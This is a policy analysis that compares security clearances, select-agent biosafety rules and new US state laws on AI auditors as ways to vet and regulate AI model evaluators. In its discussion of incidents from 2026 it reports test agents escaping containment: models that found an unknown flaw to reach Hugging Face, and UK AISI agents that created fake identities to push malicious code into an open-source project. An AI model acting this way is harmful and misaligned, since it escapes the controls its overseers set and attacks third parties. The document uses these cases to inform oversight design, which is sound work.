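DCSA publishes no average time for a facility clearance. ISI, which sells help with the process, says in *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck* that getting a clearance routinely takes 180 days or longer. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, published on the same job board as Jones's guide, gives better figures for staff investigations in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

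| | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Application packages a year | 1,500 to 1,700, of which DCSA returns 67% as incomplete | Jones |
| Facility clearances issued, fiscal 2025 | 1,132 | Jones |
| Facility cases pending, fiscal 2025 | 247 | Jones |
| Secret clearance for one person | 109 days (target 40) | *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* |
| Top Secret clearance for one person | 220 days (target 75) | *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* |
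| Cleared facilities | More than 12,500 | GAO |
| Security reviews, fiscal 2025 | More than 4,600 | GAO |
| DCSA's industrial security staff | 479 | GAO |

If the nonprofit's managers have never held clearances and submit their requests on day 45, the wait would be about 154 days for Secret (45 + 109) and 265 days for Top Secret (45 + 220), based on these figures. This estimate is rough because DCSA can grant an interim clearance sooner, and a rejected package or a foreign investor would add time.

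Even the shorter wait is far longer than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose as a minimum for testing a model. But the nonprofit wouldn't have to wait again for the next release, provided it still had classified work, because a facility clearance isn't tied to a method or a model. Accreditation, by contrast, covers only the tests in its scope.

Most of the returned packages fail on avoidable errors. According to DCSA's newsletter, as Jones reports it, the causes are errors in ownership charts, vague answers about foreign influence, and lists of managers that contradict the organization's own governance documents. DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) was meant to reduce this rework. The government funds the investigations, so the applicant pays no fee, but the applicant does pay for the security officer, the training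 and any secure rooms.

DCSA assesses only about 49 percent of the 9,370 facilities that should be assessed every year, according to Jones, and officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year a review is delayed. Inspectors recorded 815 security violations in fiscal 2025. ExecutiveGov reports that nearly 60 percent of them were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. METR made much the same mistake with its database in May. Cleared contractors made it several hundred times in fiscal 2025, even though they have trained security officers and a federal inspector.

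Britain's system is similar. A company that will hold material classified as Secret or above on its premises needs a Facility Security Clearance (formerly List X status) and, as in the United States, a sponsor. Its staff typically need a Security Check for Secret material and Developed Vetting for regular access to Top Secret. Nationality rules are looser than in the United States. A foreign national can pass a Security Check, although vetting officers normally look for about five years' residence in Britain, and departments reserve some posts for British citizens.

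### What a clearance attests

A facility clearance is evidence about the people who control an organization, its exposure to foreign pressure, and its ability to handle secrets. This covers much of what AI evaluation needs for secrecy, and accreditors barely examine control or foreign pressure.

A facility security clearance is not evidence of competence. None of the nine conditions in the US rule concerns technical skill, because the agency awarding the contract is supposed to judge that itself.

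The ownership review can also give a false impression of independence. DCSA asks about foreign influence, so an evaluator that earns all its income from one American developer has nothing to report. The sponsorship rule could even increase the developer's influence, since a developer with its own facility clearance and a classified contract to share could sponsor the evaluator it preferred and decline to sponsor a harsher one.

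An evaluator also could not use a clearance to reassure the public, because the rule forbids contractors to use their clearances for advertising or promotion, except in job advertisements for cleared staff. An accredited laboratory, by contrast, prints its accreditation on its reports because customers are supposed to rely on it.

DCSA's specialists review the security controls on any computer system that will process classified information, and such systems are normally cut off from the public internet. A hacking test on one of them would be well contained, but only as a side effect of rules meant to protect secrets. The clearance doesn't extend that protection to the evaluator's other machines.

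### Where classified work already enters AI testing

Some questions about frontier models can't be answered without classified information. For example, an evaluator can't check whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is accurate without someone who knows how to build one.

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment in 2024. Anthropic and the agency then built a filter that flags worrying conversations about nuclear topics. In 2025 Anthropic announced the filter's purpose and its 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests, while the weapons knowledge stayed with the government. This is probably the best example of classified testing producing something that people without clearances can use.

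CAISI, the US government's evaluator, does broader testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, access to major Anthropic and OpenAI models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). CAISI also leads a task force, set up in 2024 when CAISI had a different name, that brings in experts from the Defense and Energy Departments. The models tested are commercial products, and the secret information is in what the experts know and the questions they ask.

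President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made more of this work classified. Signed on June 2, it gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

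The order also called for a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These closely resemble entry requirements for evaluators, though here they apply to the government.

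Few people know what the requirements are. The White House said it had finished the framework on time, but an official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios also reported that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It remained secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* whether it would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to UK AISI, which depends on American developers for access.

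The order gives private evaluators no explicit role. It describes trusted partners as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which suggests banks and utilities more than testing organizations. A private group would need clearances to help run the classified benchmark, but not to test the same model under a contract with the developer.

Commentators dispute how voluntary the arrangement is. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models from the public. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The order disclaims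 any mandatory license, and Just Security argues that imposing one would have required existing statutory authority or a new law. Still, a company that had just seen a competitor lose its main product would hardly have felt free to refuse. The government could use the same pressure to make developers hire only cleared evaluators, without issuing a public rule.

### Most of what evaluators hold is not classified

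A clearance requirement for all evaluators would conflict with the definition of classified information. With few exceptions, the US government can classify information only if it owns, produces or controls it. Anthropic's weights, OpenAI's system prompts and the results of a private test don't qualify. The main exception is nuclear weapons design information, which the law treats as restricted regardless of who produces it.

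An evaluator with a purely commercial contract has no need for classified information, so it can't get a clearance. Jones reports that DCSA already discontinues clearance packages when a contract calls for background checks or access to a computer system but not for classified information. Congress could change the law, or the government could take control of the most dangerous models and classify what evaluators learn about them. Either would be a much larger step than vetting a few dozen organizations.

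The sponsorship rule also gives an evaluator no way to prove itself if the government has no use for it. A laboratory can apply for accreditation by paying a fee. To get a clearance, however, a group that plans to criticize federal AI policy, or to test something no agency has thought of, would have to find an official or a cleared contractor willing to vouch for its usefulness.

The citizenship requirement would exclude many people who do this work, because AI research draws heavily on foreign talent. Only US citizens can hold a US personnel clearance. Foreigners with urgently needed skills can receive limited authorizations, but these are rare and don't extend to Top Secret. The organization must also be American, so an evaluator in London could not qualify, although allied governments can vouch for their own companies under security agreements. If four of the nonprofit's ten employees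 were foreign nationals, its cleared team would have at most six people and might not include the person who designed the test.

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic is an example of a nationality rule applied to unclassified information. The order was quick and required no investigations, but it treated a safety researcher with a foreign passport the same as a hostile agent. Americans also lost access to the models.

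The other major drawback of clearance is that it restricts what evaluators can publish. Classified findings can go only to people with clearances and a need to know them, and a cleared employee who wants to write about related matters may have to submit the text for government review first. Evaluators already have trouble publishing what they learn about developers. With classified work, the government could also withhold findings for its own reasons, such as to avoid embarrassing an agency that had already bought the model. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the June order. If that report is accurate, secrecy around the classified program has already spread to work that the center used to publish.

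A classified store of test results might also attract attackers. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems creates a target.

### Cleared teams inside open organizations

Clearing only part of an organization could answer some of these objections. American universities have done this for decades. Most of a campus stays open to foreign students and free to publish, while a few cleared researchers work on classified projects, sometimes at a government site. An evaluator could likewise send three cleared employees to an Energy Department facility to handle the nuclear questions and leave everything else to the rest of its staff.

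Clearing only some of the staff works better for a university than for an evaluator with ten employees. The organization's senior manager must have a clearance, so a nonprofit with a British director would need to appoint someone else or set up an American subsidiary. Uncleared staff would also have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence. If the cleared team reported that a model was dangerous, its colleagues could check the arithmetic in an unclassified summary but couldn't review the test questions.

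The US rule allows a limited clearance that might suit this field. An agency can request one that covers a single contract and only that agency's information, if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk. The evaluator must still meet the normal conditions, so a limited clearance doesn't solve the citizenship problem, but it would keep one classified project from giving the evaluator general access.

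The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using organizations that already have clearances. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's national security center, as outside assessors under the June order. There are 42 such centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money because their agreements restrict outside work.

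The proposal would add a needed outside check on the NSA's director, who has a leading role in setting the threshold and also decides which models cross it. But the centers depend on the agencies that sponsor them, and several of the centers named work closely with the agencies whose judgment they would be checking. This makes them much less independent of the Pentagon than of OpenAI. They would be a sensible choice for checking a classified benchmark, but they could not adequately replace evaluators who can publish findings that neither the company nor the government likes.

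The government could also bring in individual experts. A national security memorandum that followed the June order calls for a reserve of leading AI experts from outside government, according to *AI: The Washington Report* (Hecht, Barron and Teo, 2026). If agencies cleared these experts in advance, the experts could join a classified test at short notice without their employers becoming defense contractors.

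### Vetting without classification

Many of the checks in a clearance don't depend on classified information. A developer or regulator could ask an evaluator for its ownership chart and foreign contracts, and require it to name a security officer and to return or destroy everything when its access ends. The developer or regulator could also run background checks on the few people who hold keys to helpful-only models.

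Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 already extends reviews of foreign ownership to many defense contracts worth more than $5 million, whether or not they involve classified information (Kitzman, 2025, *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI*, a DCSA briefing). Congress evidently thought that who controls a supplier could matter even when the supplier holds no classified information.

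The government has also vetted organizations for access to particular models. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted entities, on the same day that Anthropic received permission to offer Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organizations. This vetting was much faster than a clearance, partly because there were no published criteria. As a result, an organization that was left out could not tell whether it had been rejected or never considered. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics feared the government was quietly choosing who got a head start.

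The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each partner does. That would fix much of the problem with little security risk, since an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that an evaluator must disclose its foreign owners.

Hurel and colleagues start by limiting access rather than vetting people. Their principles include giving each evaluator only the access it needs and ending that access when the work is done. They also warn against letting security concerns get in the way of safety-critical evaluation. Access limits reduce the damage a careless or disloyal employee can do, regardless of nationality. They are less effective against someone who needs broad access and intends to abuse it, which is the risk background investigations are meant to address. Using both measures would be reasonable for white-box access or work inside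 a developer's offices.

### Would clearance have prevented the failures of 2026?

The leak of Mythos Preview is the most promising case for clearance, because the group that gained access reportedly included an Anthropic contractor. A background investigation might have found something about that person, and the threat of prison might have deterred them. But the group seems to have acted out of curiosity, which is hard to detect in a background investigation. Jack Teixeira, an American airman, held a Top Secret clearance when he posted classified documents to a private chat group in 2022 and 2023, apparently to impress his friends.

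The group also relied on guessing the model's online location. Checking each user's permission for that particular model would have stopped them, whether or not anyone had a clearance. The clearance system requires such controls for classified computers, which may be its more useful lesson for AI companies. Clearing everyone with legitimate access, perhaps thousands of people, would also have been a huge job.

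Clearance would probably not have protected METR's key. The key gave access only to public models, so it would not have been classified, and inspectors would not have seen the researcher's personal server. A security officer might have forbidden staff to keep work credentials on personal machines, but METR could adopt that rule without a federal investigation.

A facility clearance alone would not have prevented the containment failures, because DCSA would not have reviewed the machines Irregular used for its commercial tests. If Irregular had moved the tests to an approved classified system, the review would very likely have caught the open internet connection, and the models would have had no real companies to attack. But that would have meant treating ordinary product testing as secret work, and checking the connection before each run would have closed the same gap.

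UK AISI is a government body, so its staff had already been through some kind of official vetting when its AI agents targeted an open-source project in July. The problem was the staff's decision to leave the internet connected, which a loyal, discreet and thoroughly investigated team could make again.

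## Biosafety registration: controlling dangerous material by laboratory, person and project

The rules for dangerous pathogens tie permission to a particular organism, room and piece of work. Rules like these might have made UK AISI rethink its open internet connection when more capable models arrived. Facility clearance and accreditation would not have, because clearance covers an organization and its people, and accreditation covers its methods.

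Biosafety levels and the US Federal Select Agent Program are separate systems, though people often confuse them. Biosafety levels describe how a laboratory should contain an organism to prevent accidental infection. The Select Agent Program controls who may hold the pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) distinguishes biosafety, which concerns accidents, from biosecurity, which concerns theft and misuse. For an AI evaluator, the nearest equivalents are containment and secrecy.

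### Containment matched to hazard

The World Health Organization sorts microorganisms into four risk groups, and each group corresponds to a biosafety level.

| Group and level | Hazard | Examples | Typical containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very unlikely to cause human disease | Harmless soil bacteria | Open bench, basic hygiene |
| 2 | May cause disease but is unlikely to spread in the community | *Staphylococcus aureus*, influenza virus | Restricted access; a ventilated cabinet for work that could splash or create a mist |
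| 3 | May cause severe disease; serious hazard to laboratory workers | Anthrax, tuberculosis | Two sets of doors, air that flows inward, all open work in a cabinet |
| 4 | Causes severe disease, usually with no effective treatment | Ebola, smallpox | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply |

The Select Agent Program ranks organisms differently from the risk groups. The bacterium that causes botulism is in risk group 2, but it is in the program's strictest tier because its toxin would make a dangerous weapon. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is in risk group 3 but isn't on the program's list.

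### How the Select Agent Program works

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a falsified letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a laboratory supplier. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, and he later pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Under a 1996 law, laboratories had to register before shipping or receiving such material.

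The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, exposed a gap in that rule. The FBI asked which laboratories held the strain, but the list was probably incomplete because laboratories that had neither sent nor received samples since April 1997 had never had to register. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the controls to possession and barred certain people from access. An AI rule that applied only when a developer granted new access would similarly miss evaluators that already had access.

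A university that wants to study plague bacteria names a responsible official, who answers for compliance, and submits a form listing the agents, the rooms, the people who will have access and the work they will do. The FBI checks each person's records. Inspectors then visit, and the university may acquire the bacteria only after it has met every requirement and received a certificate. After that, it keeps an inventory, gets approval before each transfer and usually renews its registration every three years.

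The check on individuals is much lighter than a clearance investigation. The FBI searches electronic records for a fixed set of disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction or illegal drug use. Foreign citizens can qualify unless they are in the country unlawfully or are nationals of a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. Nationals of listed states can still qualify if they are permanent US residents. The Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report lists 4,210 approvals and 18 refusals in 2024. Four of the 18 people appealed unsuccessfully.

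Registration also covers the project. A laboratory has to amend its registration before it adds an agent, a room or a new line of work, and the program approved 960 such amendments in 2024. Some experiments need separate permission, including any that would make an agent resistant to a drug in a way that could make the disease harder to control. The program received two requests for such experiments in 2024 and approved both. The Federation of American Scientists cites a count of four violation cases, two of which led to civil penalties ranging from $40,000 to $1 million.

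Stricter rules apply to Tier 1, the agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties or economic damage. Laboratories that hold them need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and a known response time for guards. They must also assess each person's suitability before granting access, keep assessing it afterwards, and brief staff every year on insider threats. The rules on staff are largely a response to the finding that the 2001 spores presumably came from a federal laboratory.

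### The program in numbers

Healio's *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015* (2016) gives earlier figures for comparison.

| | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organizations at year's end | 291 | 230 |
| Inspections | 216 | 196 |
| Approvals of individuals | 4,426 | 4,210 |
| Individuals refused | 16 | 18 |
| Approved transfers | 463 | 231 |

At the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 organizations held registrations for Tier 1 agents. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations that year.

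The program received no reports of theft and nine of loss. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the program attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping. There were also 273 reports of releases, which include any exposure of a worker or escape past the primary barrier, such as a needlestick or a spill outside a cabinet. None made anyone ill. In one early year, however, seven laboratory workers fell ill, according to the CDC, the public health agency that helps run the program. The program reports no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003, and no known illness among the public, from work in regulated laboratories.

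According to the Federal Select Agent Program (2026), inspectors took an average of 19 days to issue a final report in 2025, despite a 43-day lapse in government funding.

New applicants can wait far longer. Of the 15 applications under review in 2024, 12 came from earlier years, including two from 2019. The program approved one of those two in 2024, and the other applicant withdrew. The annual report doesn't explain the delays, and some applicants may have been slow to finish their laboratories. Developers would release several generations of frontier models during a five-year wait.

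### High-containment laboratories outside the program

A laboratory that grows tuberculosis bacteria needs level 3 containment but doesn't have to register with the Select Agent Program. Its own institution and its funders often provide the main checks. National Institutes of Health guidelines govern recombinant DNA work at institutions that receive federal money for it. Most universities rely on their own biosafety committees to oversee research that others could misuse, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016). A privately funded company that works with unmodified tuberculosis bacteria could fall outside both arrangements, although workplace safety law would still apply.

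Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told the Federation of American Scientists that US pathogen research outside the select agent rules was "nearly completely unmonitored". He said this when the rules named only two kinds of restricted experiment, and they now name three. The federal government has also intervened more directly in one area, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported in July 2026. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.)

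Canada's rules cover far more laboratories. The *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) requires almost anyone who works with a human pathogen in risk group 2 or above to have a license. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026) lists universities, hospitals, vaccine developers and food companies among those covered. The minister may issue a license if the work "poses no undue risk" to the public.

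| | US Select Agent Program | Canada's licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A listed agent or toxin | A human pathogen in risk group 2 or above, or a regulated toxin |
| Size in 2024 | 230 organizations | 1,052 active licenses |
| Checks on individuals | Everyone with access | Only people with access to security-sensitive agents |
| Named person | Responsible official | Biological safety officer with relevant knowledge |
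| Incident reports | Immediately | Without delay, with a follow-up in 15 or 30 days |

The broad reach of the Canadian law is tolerable partly because its most intrusive requirement, vetting by the police and the intelligence service, applies only to security-sensitive agents. About 93 percent of the licenses are for risk group 2. CMPT's *HPTA*, a guide from a Canadian proficiency-testing program, notes that the vetting is separate from an ordinary government clearance.

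Two rules in the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Roles and responsibilities of individuals associated with a Pathogen and Toxin Licence* (2026) would transfer to AI with little change. A person needs the special clearance to enter a security-sensitive area "remotely or in person", so a remote login counts as entry. Anyone who intends to make a pathogen more harmful, or more resistant to treatment, must first tell the license holder and the safety officer in writing. An evaluator could give the same kind of notice before fine-tuning a model to bring out dangerous abilities.

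In Canada, exposure reports required "without delay" can still take days. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, counted 71 confirmed exposures affecting 132 people, with one confirmed and two suspected infections. The median report arrived five days after the incident.

### What the US rules did to research

Scientists warned that the laws of 2001 and 2002 would drive people out of the field. In 2010 Dias and colleagues tested this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by comparing publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the select agent rules don't cover. They counted papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations between institutions, and compared the number of papers with research funding.

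Most of the fears proved wrong. The number of papers rose after 2002, new researchers arrived, and more institutions took part. But authors left the field faster than before, while *Klebsiella* researchers did not. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research. The anthrax decline occurred only in work that did not require live, virulent bacteria, which makes it harder to blame the access rules directly.

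The most striking change was in cost.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* research also became more expensive, by a factor of 1.53, so something other than the select agent rules was raising costs. Dividing by that factor leaves an increase by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax (5.67 ÷ 1.53) and 1.5 for Ebola (2.33 ÷ 1.53).

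Even these lower figures probably overstate what the rules cost. Biodefense funding surged at the same time, and some of it may have paid for expensive work that yields few papers. Morse notes that the study did not account for the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal work at levels 3 and 4. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft. The rules very likely made research more expensive, but this study cannot show by how much.

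About 40 percent of the select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had spent research funds on security upgrades, and more than 20 percent said the rules affected their collaborations. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* gives official estimates of the first-year cost, which ranged from $23,400 to $730,400 per institution. In a survey published in 2009, however, 93 percent of researchers agreed that the agents should be regulated, and respondents rated the check on individuals as the most effective part of the rules.

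There is little later evidence. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) argued that extra requirements slowed work in level 4 laboratories. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* (2024) still called for an assessment of the rules' long-term effect on anthrax research. The number of people with access to select agents in the United States fell from more than 13,000 in 2012 to 8,902 in 2024, but the cause could be funding, changes to the list or the burden of the rules.

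The security benefit is equally hard to measure. Between 2004 and 2010 the program received no reports of theft and confirmed one loss in 3,412 transfers. That is a good record, but nobody kept comparable figures before the rules existed.

A similar cost might affect AI evaluators more, because select agent researchers had a surge in federal funding to help cover it. If the cost of each test rose by 50% and an evaluator's budget stayed the same, the evaluator could run only two-thirds as many tests.

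### Where the comparison with AI holds

Grading containment by hazard is appropriate for reduced-safeguard models, provided the grade depends on the work as well as the model. A model has little opportunity to harm outsiders when it answers multiple-choice questions without tools, but plenty when it runs as a hacking agent. The botulism example also suggests grading containment and secrecy separately. A helpful-only model with deep knowledge of biology and little skill at hacking might need only a simple sandbox but very careful protection of its access keys.

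Naming a responsible person would also help. Nobody was watching UK AISI's evaluation for three days in July, and METR lost a key through a researcher's personal server. A named official would have had to know who was monitoring the runs and where staff kept their keys. Canadian law lets the safety officer demand records and forbids anyone to obstruct the officer's work. An evaluator with ten employees might struggle to give an officer that independence, since the obvious candidate may also be running the tests.

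Mandatory incident reporting may be the most useful rule to borrow from biosafety, because laboratories have to report a release even if it harms no one. Under a similar rule, METR would have reported its misplaced data in May. A common body that received such reports could also spot a pattern that no single customer can see. Google's models entered three companies' servers in May during tests that involved Irregular. A prompt report might have led the other developers that used Irregular to search their records well before July. But an incident can't be reported until someone notices it, and Anthropic took months to find its January intrusion.

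### Where it breaks down

An inventory works because a missing vial leaves a gap on the shelf. Someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. A count could also miss a thief who took a few cells and grew a culture from them, but that thief would have to get into the laboratory, whereas a person could copy weights over a network from another country. Evaluators rarely hold weights anyway. They hold access keys, which suit an inventory better than pathogens do because a developer can give each key an expiry date and cancel it if it goes missing, which no one can do with a stolen culture.

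The select agent list also relies on experts already knowing what is dangerous, whereas evaluators test a new model to find out. Biosafety rules partly address this problem for hospital laboratories, which often learn what is in a sample only after handling it. An unregistered laboratory that identifies a select agent in a sample must notify the program and then register, transfer the sample or destroy it. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't protect anyone before the agent is identified. Of the 945 people who received medical follow-up after releases in 2024, 876 were at unregistered organizations. The figure shows how many exposures happen where people have no reason to expect a dangerous agent, but it isn't evidence of carelessness, because unregistered laboratories presumably handle far more samples than registered ones.

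For AI, it would be safer to start each new model under strict containment and relax the restrictions as results come in. The preamble to the Canadian act supports this kind of caution, stating that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures. Testing would be most restricted in its first days, when developers most want answers.

A model can also look for weaknesses in its containment on its own. The models that reached Hugging Face found a software flaw that nobody had known about. Bacteria don't search for flaws, so a ventilated cabinet that passes inspection should keep working until a part fails or someone misuses it. Infected animals are a closer parallel, and the program's examples of how releases happen include bites and scratches, but an animal cannot study the design of its cage and write a program to open it. Containment that was adequate for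 one model may therefore fail with the next, even if nobody has changed the equipment.

Finally, unlike anthrax, a model may be released to the public soon after it is tested. Once the developer releases it, there is little reason to restrict an evaluator's use of the public version, though the version with reduced safeguards still needs protection. If the developer publishes the weights, most of the reason for controlling access disappears.

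Biology faces a milder form of this problem, because people with some training can isolate many select agents from nature. The rules still make these agents harder to steal or order by mail, and they let prosecutors charge anyone who holds one illegally. The list changes slowly, and the law requires a review every two years. *Trimming tiers* (2025) proposes experiments and thresholds that would let regulators lower an agent's status when the evidence supports it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) criticizes US biosecurity tools for not keeping pace with technology. A list of hazardous AI models would need review with every major release.

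### UK AISI's July test under select agent rules

UK AISI's hacking exercise is a good test of the scheme because the open internet connection was deliberate. The institute would have been subject to the rules even though it is a government body. Federal laboratories make up 13 percent of the organizations registered with the US program, and Canada's act also binds the government.

If UK AISI's registration had listed each model together with the planned work, adding Mythos 5 to the exercise would first have required an amendment. Someone outside the team would then have had to consider whether a connection acceptable for the older models was still acceptable for Mythos 5.

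That reviewer might have given approval, since Anthropic's own checks had not revealed how Mythos 5 would behave and UK AISI had a legitimate reason for wanting realistic conditions. A reviewer with a containment standard to apply would have been better placed to refuse, because an agent with reduced safeguards and an open connection has almost no barrier around it. The review would also have had to be quick, because UK AISI used seven models in this one exercise and waiting weeks for each approval would have prevented much of the testing.

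The rule on releases would have applied once UK AISI noticed the activity on July 28, because an agent that creates fake identities to push malicious code into a real project has clearly got outside its test, even though it broke through no barrier. UK AISI would have had to notify the regulator immediately, and the regulator could then have alerted OpenAI, whose model was also involved, several days sooner than UK AISI did. Only live monitoring, required as a condition of registration, could have shortened the three days in which nobody was watching.

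## Laws that register, license or set qualifications for AI auditors

The AI laws that American states passed in 2026 regulate who may sell the service of checking whether a developer complies with the law, whereas biosafety rules regulate who may handle a dangerous organism. The state laws cover the auditor's conflicts of interest in much more depth than what the auditor holds or runs while doing the work.

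Europe has gone further on evaluators, though mostly through a voluntary code. The rules adopted so far compare as follows.

| Measure | Who must qualify | What the rules look at | Who can revoke | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 (register, from 2029) | Anyone who offers or conducts an audit of controls needed to comply with state law | Disclosures at entry; independence, skills and records afterwards | A state agency | No duty |
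| California SB 813 (designation, criteria due by 2028) | Auditors that want the title of independent verification organization | Skill in assessing risk, staff, conflicts, independence | The same agency | Lapses in cybersecurity count toward losing the title |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits, from 2028) | The auditor that a large developer hires | Competence and financial interests | Nobody, though the state can penalize the developer | The developer may impose security rules |
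| EU code of practice | Evaluators that a signatory hires | Expertise, experience, information security | Nobody, because the signatory chooses | Information security and confidentiality, in general terms |
| EU AI Act | Experts whom the European Commission appoints to test a model | Expertise, independence, diligence | The Commission | A legal duty of confidentiality |

None of these measures requires containment, which failed in most of the harmful incidents of 2026.

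### California's register

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditors on September 9, 2026. The first, *AB 1405* (enacted text at CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of auditors at the state's Government Operations Agency. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The definition isn't limited to frontier models, so the register could include firms that audit hiring software as well as firms that audit Anthropic.

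An applicant gives its name and contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It may black out trade secrets. The agency publishes the filing and issues a number, and the statute does not provide for any examination or inspection beforehand.

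Most of the law's requirements apply after registration. An auditor may not accept an audit if it has a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although ordinary payment for the audit doesn't count. It may not evaluate its own work. Staff may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit, and anyone who worked there on the matter under audit within the past 12 months may not take part. The team must collectively have the skills the audit needs, and each report must describe what the auditor could not assess or see.

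Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. It can remove an auditor from the register after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. The text sets no penalty for conducting audits without ever registering, so any penalty would have to come from other laws.

A licensed accounting firm that follows its profession's standards automatically satisfies the law's rules on independence and reporting, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates any complaints. Although the board knows how to judge conflicts of interest, it has no obvious way to judge whether an accountant understood a test of biological capabilities.

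Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions would have opened the register in 2027, barred auditors from joining an audited company for 12 months after the audit, and forbidden them to disclose confidential information except in certain circumstances. The enacted law has neither the cooling-off period nor the confidentiality rule. Audit contracts will presumably require confidentiality, but they are unlikely to include a cooling-off period, because a company that wants to hire its auditor's best people has no reason to ask for one.

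The register may also be expensive. The agency expected an earlier version to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The law lets the agency set fees to recover no more than its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole estimate, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, compared with the $18,250 that a cryptography laboratory pays for its first year of federal accreditation. The figure of 100 auditors is a guess, and the final version may cost less to run.

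### California's designated verifiers

The second law creates a more selective status than the register, which has no real entry check. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the same agency to publish, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency verify the application.

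The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from those companies but may not let the payment depend on the result. Once designated, it reports every year on its methods, governance and relevant funding.

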